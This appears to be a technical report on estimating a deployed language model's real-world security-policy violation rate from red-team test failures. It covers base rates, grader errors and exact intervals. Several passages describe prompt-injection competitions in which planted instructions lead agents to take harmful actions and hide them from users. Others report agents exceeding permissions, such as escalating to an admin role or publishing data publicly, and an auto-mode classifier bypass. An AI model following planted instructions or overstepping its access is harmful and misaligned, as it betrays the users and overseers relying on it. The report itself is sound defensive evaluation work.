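# Estimating how often a deployed AI model breaks its security policy from test-suite failure rates

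## What is being estimated

Before releasing a large language model, developers test it for behaviour that their rules forbid. They send it a fixed set of inputs, some of them attacks and some ordinary requests, and count the failures. But whoever decides on the release usually needs to know how many failures to expect in real use. Estimating that from the test count takes a short probability calculation and several assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

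The rest of this report uses one invented example. A model handles 10 million requests a month, of which 0.1% are malicious. Before release, the developer tested it on 1,000 malicious inputs and 5,000 benign ones. It failed on 40 of the malicious inputs (4%) and one of the benign inputs (0.02%). The developer wants to estimate how many failures to expect in a month of real traffic.

### The terms

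A security policy is the written set of rules on what the model must not do or disclose. Typical rules forbid it to leak credentials or to follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page. A violation is one output or action that breaks the policy, as judged by a stated rule. The judging rule needs care because it can produce an indisputable count that doesn't measure safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately absurd example, a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

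The attack battery is the fixed suite of malicious and benign test inputs on which the developer runs the model before or during deployment. The malicious failure rate, *a*, is the share of malicious inputs on which the model violates its security policy. Most of the literature calls this the attack success rate. The benign failure rate, *b*, is the share of benign inputs on which the model violates the policy. In the example, *a* is 4% and *b* is 0.02%.

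A model can cause a security failure without an attacker, so *b* can be above zero. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies computer-use agents, models that operate a computer on someone's behalf, and reports harm even though it excludes every form of adversarial manipulation. In one case, an agent working on a harmless task made unnecessary changes to the security settings of SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a machine remotely. The researchers searched for such cases by making small changes to benign tasks, so their examples don't provide an estimate of *b*.

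The malicious share, *p*, is the fraction of real inputs that are malicious. Other fields call it the prevalence or the base rate. Because the developer chose how many attacks to put in the battery, *p* has to come from evidence about real traffic instead. The violation rate, *r*, is the number of violations per real request, and it is the quantity to forecast.

### From two failure rates to one

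Take N real requests. Of these, pN are malicious, and the model commits a violation on a share *a* of them, which makes apN violations. The other (1 − p)N are benign and produce b(1 − p)N violations. Add the two counts and divide by N:

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is the law of total probability for two cases. If V means "the request leads to a violation" and M means "the request is malicious", then P(V) = P(M) × P(V | M) + P(not M) × P(V | not M), where the bar means "given that". The law holds whenever each request belongs to exactly one of the two classes, so the developer needs a rule for ambiguous cases. For example, an innocent user may ask for a summary of a web page that contains planted instructions. Because the input contains an attack, the sensible rule is to count the request as malicious both in the battery and in traffic.

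| | Requests a month | Failure rate | Violations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |
| Benign | 9,990,000 | 0.02% | 1,998 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 0.024% | 2,398 |

So the answer is about 2,400 a month, or one request in roughly 4,200.

Five out of six of those violations involve no attacker. The model is 200 times less likely to fail on a benign request than on a malicious one, but benign requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. At these failure rates, the two kinds of request cause equal numbers of violations when about 0.5% of requests are malicious, and below that share ordinary use causes most of them. This matters to a developer deciding where to put effort, because halving *a* would prevent 200 violations a month and halving *b* would prevent 999. However, *b* rests on a single failure in 5,000 tests, and one more failure would have raised the forecast to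 about 4,400, so both rates need intervals around them.

The shortcut applies the battery's pooled failure rate to all traffic. The model failed on 41 of the 6,000 inputs in the battery, or 0.68%, and 0.68% of 10 million is about 68,000 violations a month. That is 28 times too many. The pooled rate is the same formula with the wrong *p*, because it uses the share of attacks in the battery (one sixth) instead of their share of traffic (one thousandth). If the battery had contained 5,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, the same model with the same two failure rates would have had a pooled rate of 3.3%, and the shortcut would have predicted about 334,000 violations. The prediction would be about five times as high, with no change in the model or its users, because it depends on the mix of inputs in the battery.

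Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this on real releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They asked whether scores on the company's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, could at least predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the scores got the direction right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model got it right 92% of the time on the same categories. The Challenging Prompts were real but hand-picked, and scores on them carried little information about the rest of the traffic.

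### The operational profile

Software engineers addressed this problem decades ago with the operational profile, which Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define as the specification of a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies in use. In their procedure, testers pick test cases in proportion to those frequencies. If testers do so strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate that users later see. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, dates the concept to a 1987 book that he wrote with Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto.

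An attack battery deliberately breaks Musa and Ackerman's rule. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix the causes, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Debug testers are right to favour hard and suspicious cases, but the resulting tally is misleading if read as a frequency. Zhao illustrates this with Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred such faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years removes 0.2. In the running example, malicious failures similarly outnumber benign ones forty to one in the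 battery, but benign failures are five times as common as malicious ones in traffic.

A developer can still use a lopsided battery for forecasting if they then reweight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in deployment. A mild imbalance arises when testers on a tight schedule skip repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, which makes failures occur faster in testing than in the field. Musa and Ackerman describe a project where failures occurred twice as fast in testing, so they halved the measured rate. For the invented battery the corresponding factor is about 28, but a developer can't calculate it from the battery alone because it depends on *p*.

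The general form of the correction is a weighted sum. In *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) divide the possible requests to a web service into non-overlapping groups. They write the probability of failure on a random request as the sum over groups of P_i × F_i, where P_i is the probability that a request falls in group i and F_i is the probability of failure within that group. The formula for *r* is this sum with two groups.

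Pietrantuono and colleagues also state the assumption this approach depends on, which is that when use changes, only the shares P_i change, while the mix of inputs inside each group stays the same. They describe it as one of the convenient assumptions that people in the field often make and that may be incorrect. In the example, it means that real attacks resemble the 1,000 in the battery closely enough to succeed 4% of the time. That figure is too high if real attackers mostly paste in old tricks from a forum, and too low if they are better than the developer's testers. Splitting the attacks into classes, each with its own failure rate and weight, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

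### When nobody knows the malicious share

Often the developer has *a* and *b* and no idea of *p*. The formula still gives something. Rearranged, it reads

r = b + p × (a − b)

which is a straight line in *p*. It starts at *b* when no request is malicious and ends at *a* when all of them are. Since *p* is a fraction between 0 and 1, *r* has to lie between the two failure rates. For the example that means between 0.02% and 4%, or between 2,000 and 400,000 violations a month.

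This range is too wide to settle most decisions, but its lower end is informative. Even with no attackers, the model would violate its policy about 2,000 times a month. Knowing even a little about the traffic lowers the upper end considerably. Each additional 0.1 percentage points of malicious traffic adds about 398 violations, so if a developer knows only that attacks make up less than 1% of requests, the upper end falls to just under 6,000. These figures assume that *a* and *b* are the failure rates in real traffic. If real attackers succeed 10% of the time rather than 4%, the true number of violations could exceed the upper end.

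### Violations per what?

So far the unit has been the request, but others are possible. Musa and Ackerman divide the continuous operation of a program into discrete "runs", each of which turns one set of inputs into one set of outputs. It is less obvious how to divide a language model's operation. Zhao mentions claims per response, per task, per conversation and per hour of service, and gives the example of a customer-support model resolving a billing dispute. The dispute may take several turns, so the assessor must decide where the task ends and how to score it if the customer gives up halfway. Williams and colleagues had graders label only the assistant's final turn in each conversation, and they report some of their rates per 100,000.

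The request is a convenient unit when the service logs and bills by request. The session, meaning one continuous conversation, suits attacks that build up over several messages, each of which looks minor on its own. Counting by user makes sense when the decision concerns accounts, such as whom to suspend. For agents, violations can also be counted per action. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls (a tool call is one use of an outside program, such as reading a file or sending a network request). If one request sets off 300 actions and one of them leaks a password, the same leak gives a violation rate of 1 per request or 1 in 300 per action.

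Any of these units works as long as *a*, *b* and *p* all use the same one. They are easy to mix up because the three numbers tend to come from different teams. Suppose the 10 million requests arrive in 2 million sessions of five requests each, and every attacker sends a single malicious request in an otherwise normal session. The 10,000 malicious requests then fall in 10,000 sessions, which is 0.5% of all sessions but still 0.1% of requests. If the abuse team reports the session figure and the testing team multiplies it by a per-request failure rate of 4% and by 10 million requests, the forecast for malicious violations is 2,000 instead of 400, even though each team's own number is correct.

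A subtler mismatch can arise from how *a* is measured. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, the conditions under which attackers work, and how the tester aggregates repeated tries. Some testers try each attack once, while others try it many times and record a success if any try works. Both call the result an attack success rate, but only a rate from single tries should be used with a count of single requests.

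### Frequency, possibility and harm

A forecast of 2,400 violations a month describes frequency, but people who ask whether a model is secure often want to know whether a determined attacker can make it break the policy at all. That depends on the number of attempts as well as the failure rate per attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) works through the example of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse) that succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent and the success rate stays fixed, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1% with a single attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400.

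The ranking of threats can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The method that makes simple random changes to the text of a request did worse on a single attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the two by *a* alone would have worried about the wrong one. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a more extreme case, in which a technique looks entirely ineffective over thousands of attempts in an evaluation, and so would enter the formula as zero, but works after a million attempts in deployment.

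A more fundamental reason to distinguish how often violations happen from whether they are possible is that attackers do not choose inputs at random. The operational profile comes from a setting where, according to Musa and Ackerman, one has to treat inputs as if they arrived at random. Ordinary users come close enough to that, but an attacker picks inputs because they might work and keeps the ones that do. Zhao therefore distinguishes reliability, which concerns failure in expected use, from security against adversaries, and says that a claim about one cannot replace an argument about the other. The violation rate applies reliability arithmetic to traffic that includes adversaries. This is defensible for forecasting a monthly total of violations, but it is a poor basis for telling a bank that nobody can extract its keys.

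The formula counts every violation equally, regardless of harm, whether the model has revealed the name of an internal server or the password to a customer database. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. At that rate per request, the model in the example would produce one such failure a month, and the forecast would rise from 2,398 to 2,399. Musa and Ackerman sorted failures into severity classes. The same can be done here, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each class and the same *p* for all, although a battery of 6,000 inputs will most likely produce no failures in the most severe class.

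## Measuring the failure rates on the test suite

The developer measures both failure rates with the same procedure. They define what counts as a violation, choose malicious and benign inputs, run the complete deployed system on them, grade the outputs, and calculate an uncertainty interval for each rate. The definition has to come first because anyone who writes it after reading the outputs will be tempted to tailor it to those outputs.

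### The violation rule

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that studies of jailbreaking rarely define success precisely, and without a definition nobody can measure a grader's accuracy. A usable definition specifies an observable event, such as the agent sending the contents of a credentials file to an outside address. It also settles borderline cases in advance, such as whether an attempted transfer counts if a filter blocks it or if the agent first asks a person for permission.

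The choice of what to count can change the measured rate several times over. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence, a filter that allows an input, blocks it or refers it to a person. One configuration wrongly flagged 11.70% of benign inputs if referrals count as flags, and 1.51% if only blocks do.

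Attack success rates have the same problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the concealment test, so its published success rate is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter did. If a security policy forbids the action whether or not the user notices, the published rates are too low by a factor of about two for Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for Claude Opus 4.5.

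### Choosing the attacks

Each malicious input should be one where compliance would break the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a published evaluation and found many that did not meet this standard. One asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The reported success rates for that category were above 80% on GPT-4. Prompts like these raise *a* whenever the model gives a helpful and harmless answer.

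The largest public source of attacks so far is a competition that Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Over a month, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated deployments, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. They made about 1.8 million attempts and produced over 62,000 violations, a success rate of 3.4%. The organisers then selected up to five strong successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and report success rates near 100% on this benchmark.

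Selection explains only part of the roughly thirtyfold gap between 3.4% and nearly 100%, because the first figure is a share of attempts and the second is the share of scenarios in which some attack worked within 10 to 100 queries. With a single query per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because their competition and benchmark failure rates are both shares of individual attacks. They also built their benchmark from attacks that had succeeded in their competition, 2,679 in all, and ran it against the competing models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 2.5% of the benchmark attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 8.5% and 45%, respectively. Choosing only attacks that had already worked on some model therefore raised the measured rate about fivefold.

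The measured failure rate also depends on which model the attacks were collected from. The 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who collects attacks from a weak model could therefore measure an *a* near zero on a strong one without learning much about it. Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had beaten.

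For a forecast, the developer should record how each attack entered the battery and report *a* separately for each attack class. In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time and attacks typed directly into the chat 5.7%. These rates, and the overall average of 12.7%, are higher than 3.4% because Zou and colleagues define the rate per user session instead of per attempt. The rate in the 2026 competition also depends heavily on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging after seeing the model's response. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The per-attempt rate matches *a* more closely, although it counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failed attack.

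Some attacks should also stay hidden from the engineers who improve the model. If they fix the 40 failures in the invented battery and rerun it, the new *a* will mostly measure how well they fixed those 40. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a better test, which included hidden attacks. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action the company's coding agent proposes and blocks dangerous ones, so that the user doesn't have to approve every step. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of attacks to learn from and kept another back. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the hidden attacks that it had previously missed. Anthropic also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the hidden attacks with the ones its engineers had seen, so it may overstate the improvement on new attacks.

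### Copies and variants

A test suite can contain far fewer distinct tests than inputs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran their filter on 5,000 records, 27% of which were surplus copies of other records. In 65.6% of the records, the text was inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a made-up message from a tool. When they grouped each text with its copies and wrapped versions, at most 1,286 independent units remained.

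Removing the surplus copies changed every metric by less than one percentage point. The wrappers distorted the metrics more, because each one appeared only with malicious texts or only with benign ones. Wrapping malicious texts raised the filter's detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0%, and wrapping benign texts cut its false alarm rate from 21.2% to 3.2%. A rule based only on the wrapper would have caught 73% of the malicious records with no false alarms.

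Counting variants as independent attacks also makes intervals too narrow. Suppose the 1,000 attacks in the invented battery were 200 ideas in five wordings each, and all five wordings of an idea always had the same result. The 40 failures would then amount to 8 failures in 200 tests. The rate would still be 4%, but its 95% interval would be 1.7% to 7.7%, instead of 2.9% to 5.4% for 1,000 independent attacks.

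Exact matching won't find near-copies of an attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, yet the largest family of near-copies among the successful attacks still had 63 members. All of them came from one participant, told the model that it was inside a simulation, and differed by a few words. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The organisers found the family by converting each attack into a vector that represents its meaning and linking attacks whose vectors were close. A developer can do the same with a test suite and treat each family as one unit when computing intervals.

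### Choosing the benign inputs

The benign part should look like ordinary traffic, so the best source is a random sample of real requests. For an agent, the sample needs long sessions in which things go wrong, because a model can break the policy while trying to get round an obstacle, and short questions would not capture this. Anthropic gives examples from its staff's use of Claude Code. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. When another user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions.

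Sampling from sessions that already look suspicious gives the wrong rate. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manual-approval sessions. Neither figure can serve as *b*, because the sample left out sessions that weren't flagged.

Someone also needs to read the benign inputs before the test to check that they are labelled correctly. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight records drawn at random from their filter's apparent false alarms. The corpus had labelled one of them benign even though it explicitly requested software to hijack a vehicle's controls. Eight records are too few to estimate the rate of labelling errors. But the invented battery has only one benign failure, so a single mislabelled attack on which the model fails would double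 the measured *b*.

### Running the deployed system

The developer should test the same system that users will get, including the system prompt, tools, filters and permission settings. Only the secrets should be fake. *CodeIPI*, a public test suite for coding agents from the UK AI Security Institute, plants dummy secrets in a file and in the agent's environment, so a leak would harm nobody.

The settings around a model can affect its failure rate as much as the model itself. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of runs when OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, gave it full access, and in 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. A product that uses one setting therefore needs the rate measured under that setting. Reasoning before answering can also change the rate. On the attacks curated by Dziemian and colleagues, Kimi K2 failed 35%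 of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

A system's behaviour can depend on how long it has been running. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their filter used different thresholds during a warm-up period, so it blocked some texts early in the run but only referred identical ones later. They noticed this because the corpus happened to contain duplicates. A developer should log the version and settings of every component and each input's position in the run, and should test a service that has already warmed up if users will meet it in that state. Each input needs only one try, because the forecast is per request.

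### Grading the outputs

The grader can be a program, a language model or a person, and the 2025 competition used all three. Zou and colleagues report that programs checked for particular tool calls, and three language models voted on behaviour that a program couldn't recognise. Participants whose attacks failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals corrected only missed violations, because no participant had a reason to appeal a success. When the organisers read some of the submissions, they found false successes. In one scenario the model's instructions forbade it to speak French, and a participant was credited with a success for making it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

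Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let TPR be the share of real violations that the grader flags, and FPR the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. Then on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the grader catches every violation and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs. A true *a* of 4% is then measured as 4.1%, which hardly matters, but a true *b* of 0.02% is measured as 0.12%, six times too high, because the 5,000 benign outputs produce about five false alarms and one real failure. The forecast of benign violations would rise from 1,998 a month to about 12,000.

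In this example, the grader would flag about 47 outputs across the whole test suite, few enough for a person to read them all and remove the ones flagged by mistake.

Missed violations are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of passes. For the malicious part, reading a random sample of passes works reasonably well. If a person reads 300 of the 960 passes and finds no missed violation, it is likely that at most about 1% of the passes are missed violations, which would add at most about ten failures to the 40 already counted. The same check is nearly useless for the benign part, where 1% of the 4,999 passes would be 50 missed violations, compared with the one failure the grader found. Lowering that limit to 0.02% would require reading about 15,000 passes without finding a missed violation, and the benign part contains only a third that many.

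The developer can better check the benign part by mixing known violations into the outputs and counting how many the grader catches. If it catches 80%, the true *b* is about 1.25 times the confirmed rate. The planted violations should resemble the accidents of ordinary use, because a grader's errors depend on what it reads. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. If the developer knows the grader's error rates on each part of the battery, it can also correct the counts by formula.

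Language-model graders may also give different verdicts on the same text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had a small language model review doubtful inputs with its randomness setting at zero, and 23 of 360 groups of identical texts still received conflicting verdicts. Grading everything twice and sending the disagreements to a person catches some of these errors.

### Exact intervals

A second battery of the same kind would rarely produce exactly 40 failures. If the tests are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of exactly k failures in n tests follows the binomial distribution:

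P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains the values of p that are compatible with the observed count. At the lower end of the 95% interval, the chance of seeing k or more failures is 2.5%. At the upper end, the chance of seeing k or fewer is 2.5%. For 40 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%. For one failure in 5,000, it runs from about 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the upper end is 220 times the lower. With 9.99 million benign requests a month, this second interval corresponds to between 50 and 11,100 violations a month.

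The more familiar formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem and fails here. For the benign part it gives −0.02% to 0.06%, though a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, its interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks of up to 100 questions. At 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks.

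They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal approximation, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. But in that simulation they drew true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so very few were close to zero. The extra width is useful for rare failures. If the true *b* were 0.0034%, a Wilson interval from 5,000 tests would contain it only about 84% of the time, because a single failure would put the interval's lower end above *b*. The exact 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time when the binomial assumptions hold. SciPy, a free Python library, computes both the Wilson and exact intervals.

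When a test finds no failures, only an upper bound is of interest. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which is the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
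| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

Even if the invented model had passed all 5,000 benign tests, the developer could not have ruled out about 6,000 benign violations a month.

### Repeated runs: the Claude Code test

The 72 and 720 in the table come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published in August 2026. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. In each scenario, outside material contained hidden instructions for a coding agent to do something irreversible, such as sending away private data. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

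If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate would be below 0.42% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario always come out the same way, there are only 72 independent results and the bound is about 4.1%. A common approximation covers the cases in between. With m runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario, n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

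independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would make the 720 runs worth about 131, for a bound of roughly 2.3%.

The test provides no estimate of ρ, because it produced no successes that could cluster. Other data suggest that clustering is strong. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 21 attack scenarios, each run 50 times against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where they never succeeded. If every scenario had a true success rate of 40%, nearly all of the observed rates would have fallen between 26% and 54%.

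The 0.42% bound applies to the average success rate over those particular 72 scenarios, provided that the runs within each scenario are independent. For a forecast about new scenarios of the same kind, the safe bound is 4.1%. Running each of the 72 scenarios once would have supported that bound just as well. A developer who can do 720 runs therefore learns more about *a* by running 720 different scenarios once each than by running 72 scenarios ten times each, although writing a scenario usually takes more work than rerunning one.

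The result is also weak evidence about how much protection auto mode adds, because the same attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With the permission checks off and no additional safeguards, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts on an unguarded model would all fail about half the time.

Trajectory Labs connected the agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, which might have lowered the success rates further. A more serious omission is attacks tailored to the models under test, since the attacks used were optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time (relayed in Willison, 2026, *Breaking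 Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Both results can be correct, because even the 4.1% bound covers only attacks like the 72 in the test.

### How many inputs are enough

To estimate a failure rate p to within a fraction d of its value, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × d²)

independent inputs. For *a*, with p = 4% and d = 0.5, that is about 370, so the 1,000 attacks in the invented battery are plenty for this purpose. For *b*, with p = 0.02%, it is about 77,000, or 15 times as many as the battery has. In both cases the developer can expect about 15 failures, because the precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of passes.

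The benign part of a test suite is often much smaller than this. UK AISI evaluated CodeIPI in April 2026 on 35 samples with planted instructions and 10 benign ones, and reported no false positives. Ten benign samples are enough to detect a defence that constantly disrupts ordinary work, but ten clean results are compatible with a benign failure rate as high as 26%.

Collecting more benign inputs would reduce the uncertainty more than writing more attacks, but testers can easily favor attacks because they are more interesting to write than ordinary requests are to collect. Ten times as many attacks, with the same 4% failure rate, would narrow the range for malicious violations from between 290 and 540 a month to between 360 and 440, but would leave the benign range at 50 to 11,100. Testing 77,000 benign inputs, with about 15 failures, would narrow the benign range to roughly 1,100 to 3,200.

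## Estimating the share of malicious inputs

The attack battery gives *a* and *b*, but *p* has to be estimated from real traffic. In the invented example, only one request in a thousand is an attack, so a reader or detector checking the traffic can easily make more mistakes than there are attacks.

### What counts as malicious

An input should be labelled malicious if doing what it asks would break the security policy, whatever the sender's intent. Intent can't be read from a log. A curious student, a consultant hired to look for weaknesses and a thief may all ask an agent to print its stored credentials in the same words, and the model is equally likely to comply with each of them. Under this rule, a well-meaning employee's request for a password that the model may not reveal counts as malicious. That is unfair to the employee, but it gives the right forecast as long as the developer sorted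 the test suite by the same rule.

Some requests are hard to classify as malicious or benign, such as one that asks for the names of an agent's secret settings but not their values. The developer can label these as doubtful and report *p* with and without them counted as malicious. If a sample of 10,000 requests contains 10 clear attacks and 8 doubtful requests, *p* is 0.18% with the doubtful requests and 0.10% without them.

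Having two people label the same requests independently shows how much the rule leaves to judgment. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, did this for a similar counting problem outside AI security. They searched five million Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, which occur in about one report in 900. Two people read the same 229 reports. The two gave opposite answers on five, and at least one of them could not decide on 17. It is easier to tell whether a report mentions a pregnancy than whether a request is an attack, so a developer should expect more disagreement.

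Planted instructions need a different unit. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that they may work without any input from the user. The user's request looks innocent, so the developer has to count the documents, pages or emails that the agent reads. If a share q of pages carries planted instructions and the agent reads k pages per request, the share of requests that meet at least one is

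1 − (1 − q)^k

If one page in 20,000 contains planted instructions, an agent that reads 20 pages per request would encounter them in 0.1% of requests, and an agent that reads 100 pages per request would encounter them in 0.5%. These estimates treat pages as independent draws. Pages from one site often carry the same planted text, and when they do, the encounters are concentrated in fewer requests.

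The developer also has to measure *p* at the same point in the system as *a*. If they ran the battery through the complete system, including filters, then *p* should include the requests that the filters block. Leaving out those requests would count the filters' effect twice, once in a lower *a* and again in a lower *p*.

### Labelling a random sample

The most direct method is to have people label a random sample of the month's requests. In a sample of 10,000, they would find about 10 malicious ones. The exact binomial interval for that count runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, or between 4,800 and 18,400 malicious requests a month.

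At one minute per request, the reading takes 167 hours, about a month of one person's working time. To estimate *p* to within a quarter of its value, the readers would need to find about 61 malicious requests, which means reading about 61,000 requests over more than 1,000 hours. Requests to agents take longer to read because a reader has to go through the retrieved pages and tool outputs as well as the user's message.

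As in grading the battery, false positives are easier to correct than misses. Someone who wrongly marks one benign request in a thousand as malicious will double the count of malicious requests, but a second person can check the twenty or so positives in under an hour. Misses go uncorrected because nobody rereads the thousands of requests labelled benign.

The work needed to protect privacy is easy to underestimate. Before people read the crash reports, the supplier had replaced names and telephone numbers with placeholders, and Rafe and Das ran a second automatic pass to remove identifiers. In one group of 58 reports, 25 still contained a name, an address or another identifier. Rafe and Das handled the file as a limited disclosure to named readers, not as anonymous data. A developer who can't make such an arrangement may have to leave out customers who have switched logging off, and attackers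 have a good reason to switch it off.

### Why most flagged requests are benign

A detector, meaning a classifier that flags inputs as malicious, can check all 10 million requests. Its sensitivity is the share of malicious requests that it flags, and its specificity is the share of benign requests that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that in the invented example, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.7%.

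| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Benign | 9,990,000 | 29,970 | 9,960,030 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 37,970 | 9,962,030 |

The detector flags 0.38% of requests, nearly four times the true malicious share, and only 21% of the flagged requests are malicious. People who hear that a detector is 99.7% accurate on benign requests tend to expect most flagged requests to be malicious. This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the condition is.

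Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Raising sensitivity does little to increase the share of alarms that are real. In the invented example, catching every attack would raise the malicious share of flagged requests from 21% to 25%, while cutting false alarms to 0.08% of benign requests would raise it to 50%.

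Axelsson worried mainly about the operators who answer alarms. He cited studies of power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false. The same loss of trust can distort an estimate of *p* if reviewers who have dismissed four flags in a row dismiss the fifth without reading it.

### Correcting the flag rate

If the developer knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the flag rate to *p*. Call the flag rate f. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for a grader's errors applies to a detector too:

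f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

f = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *p* gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

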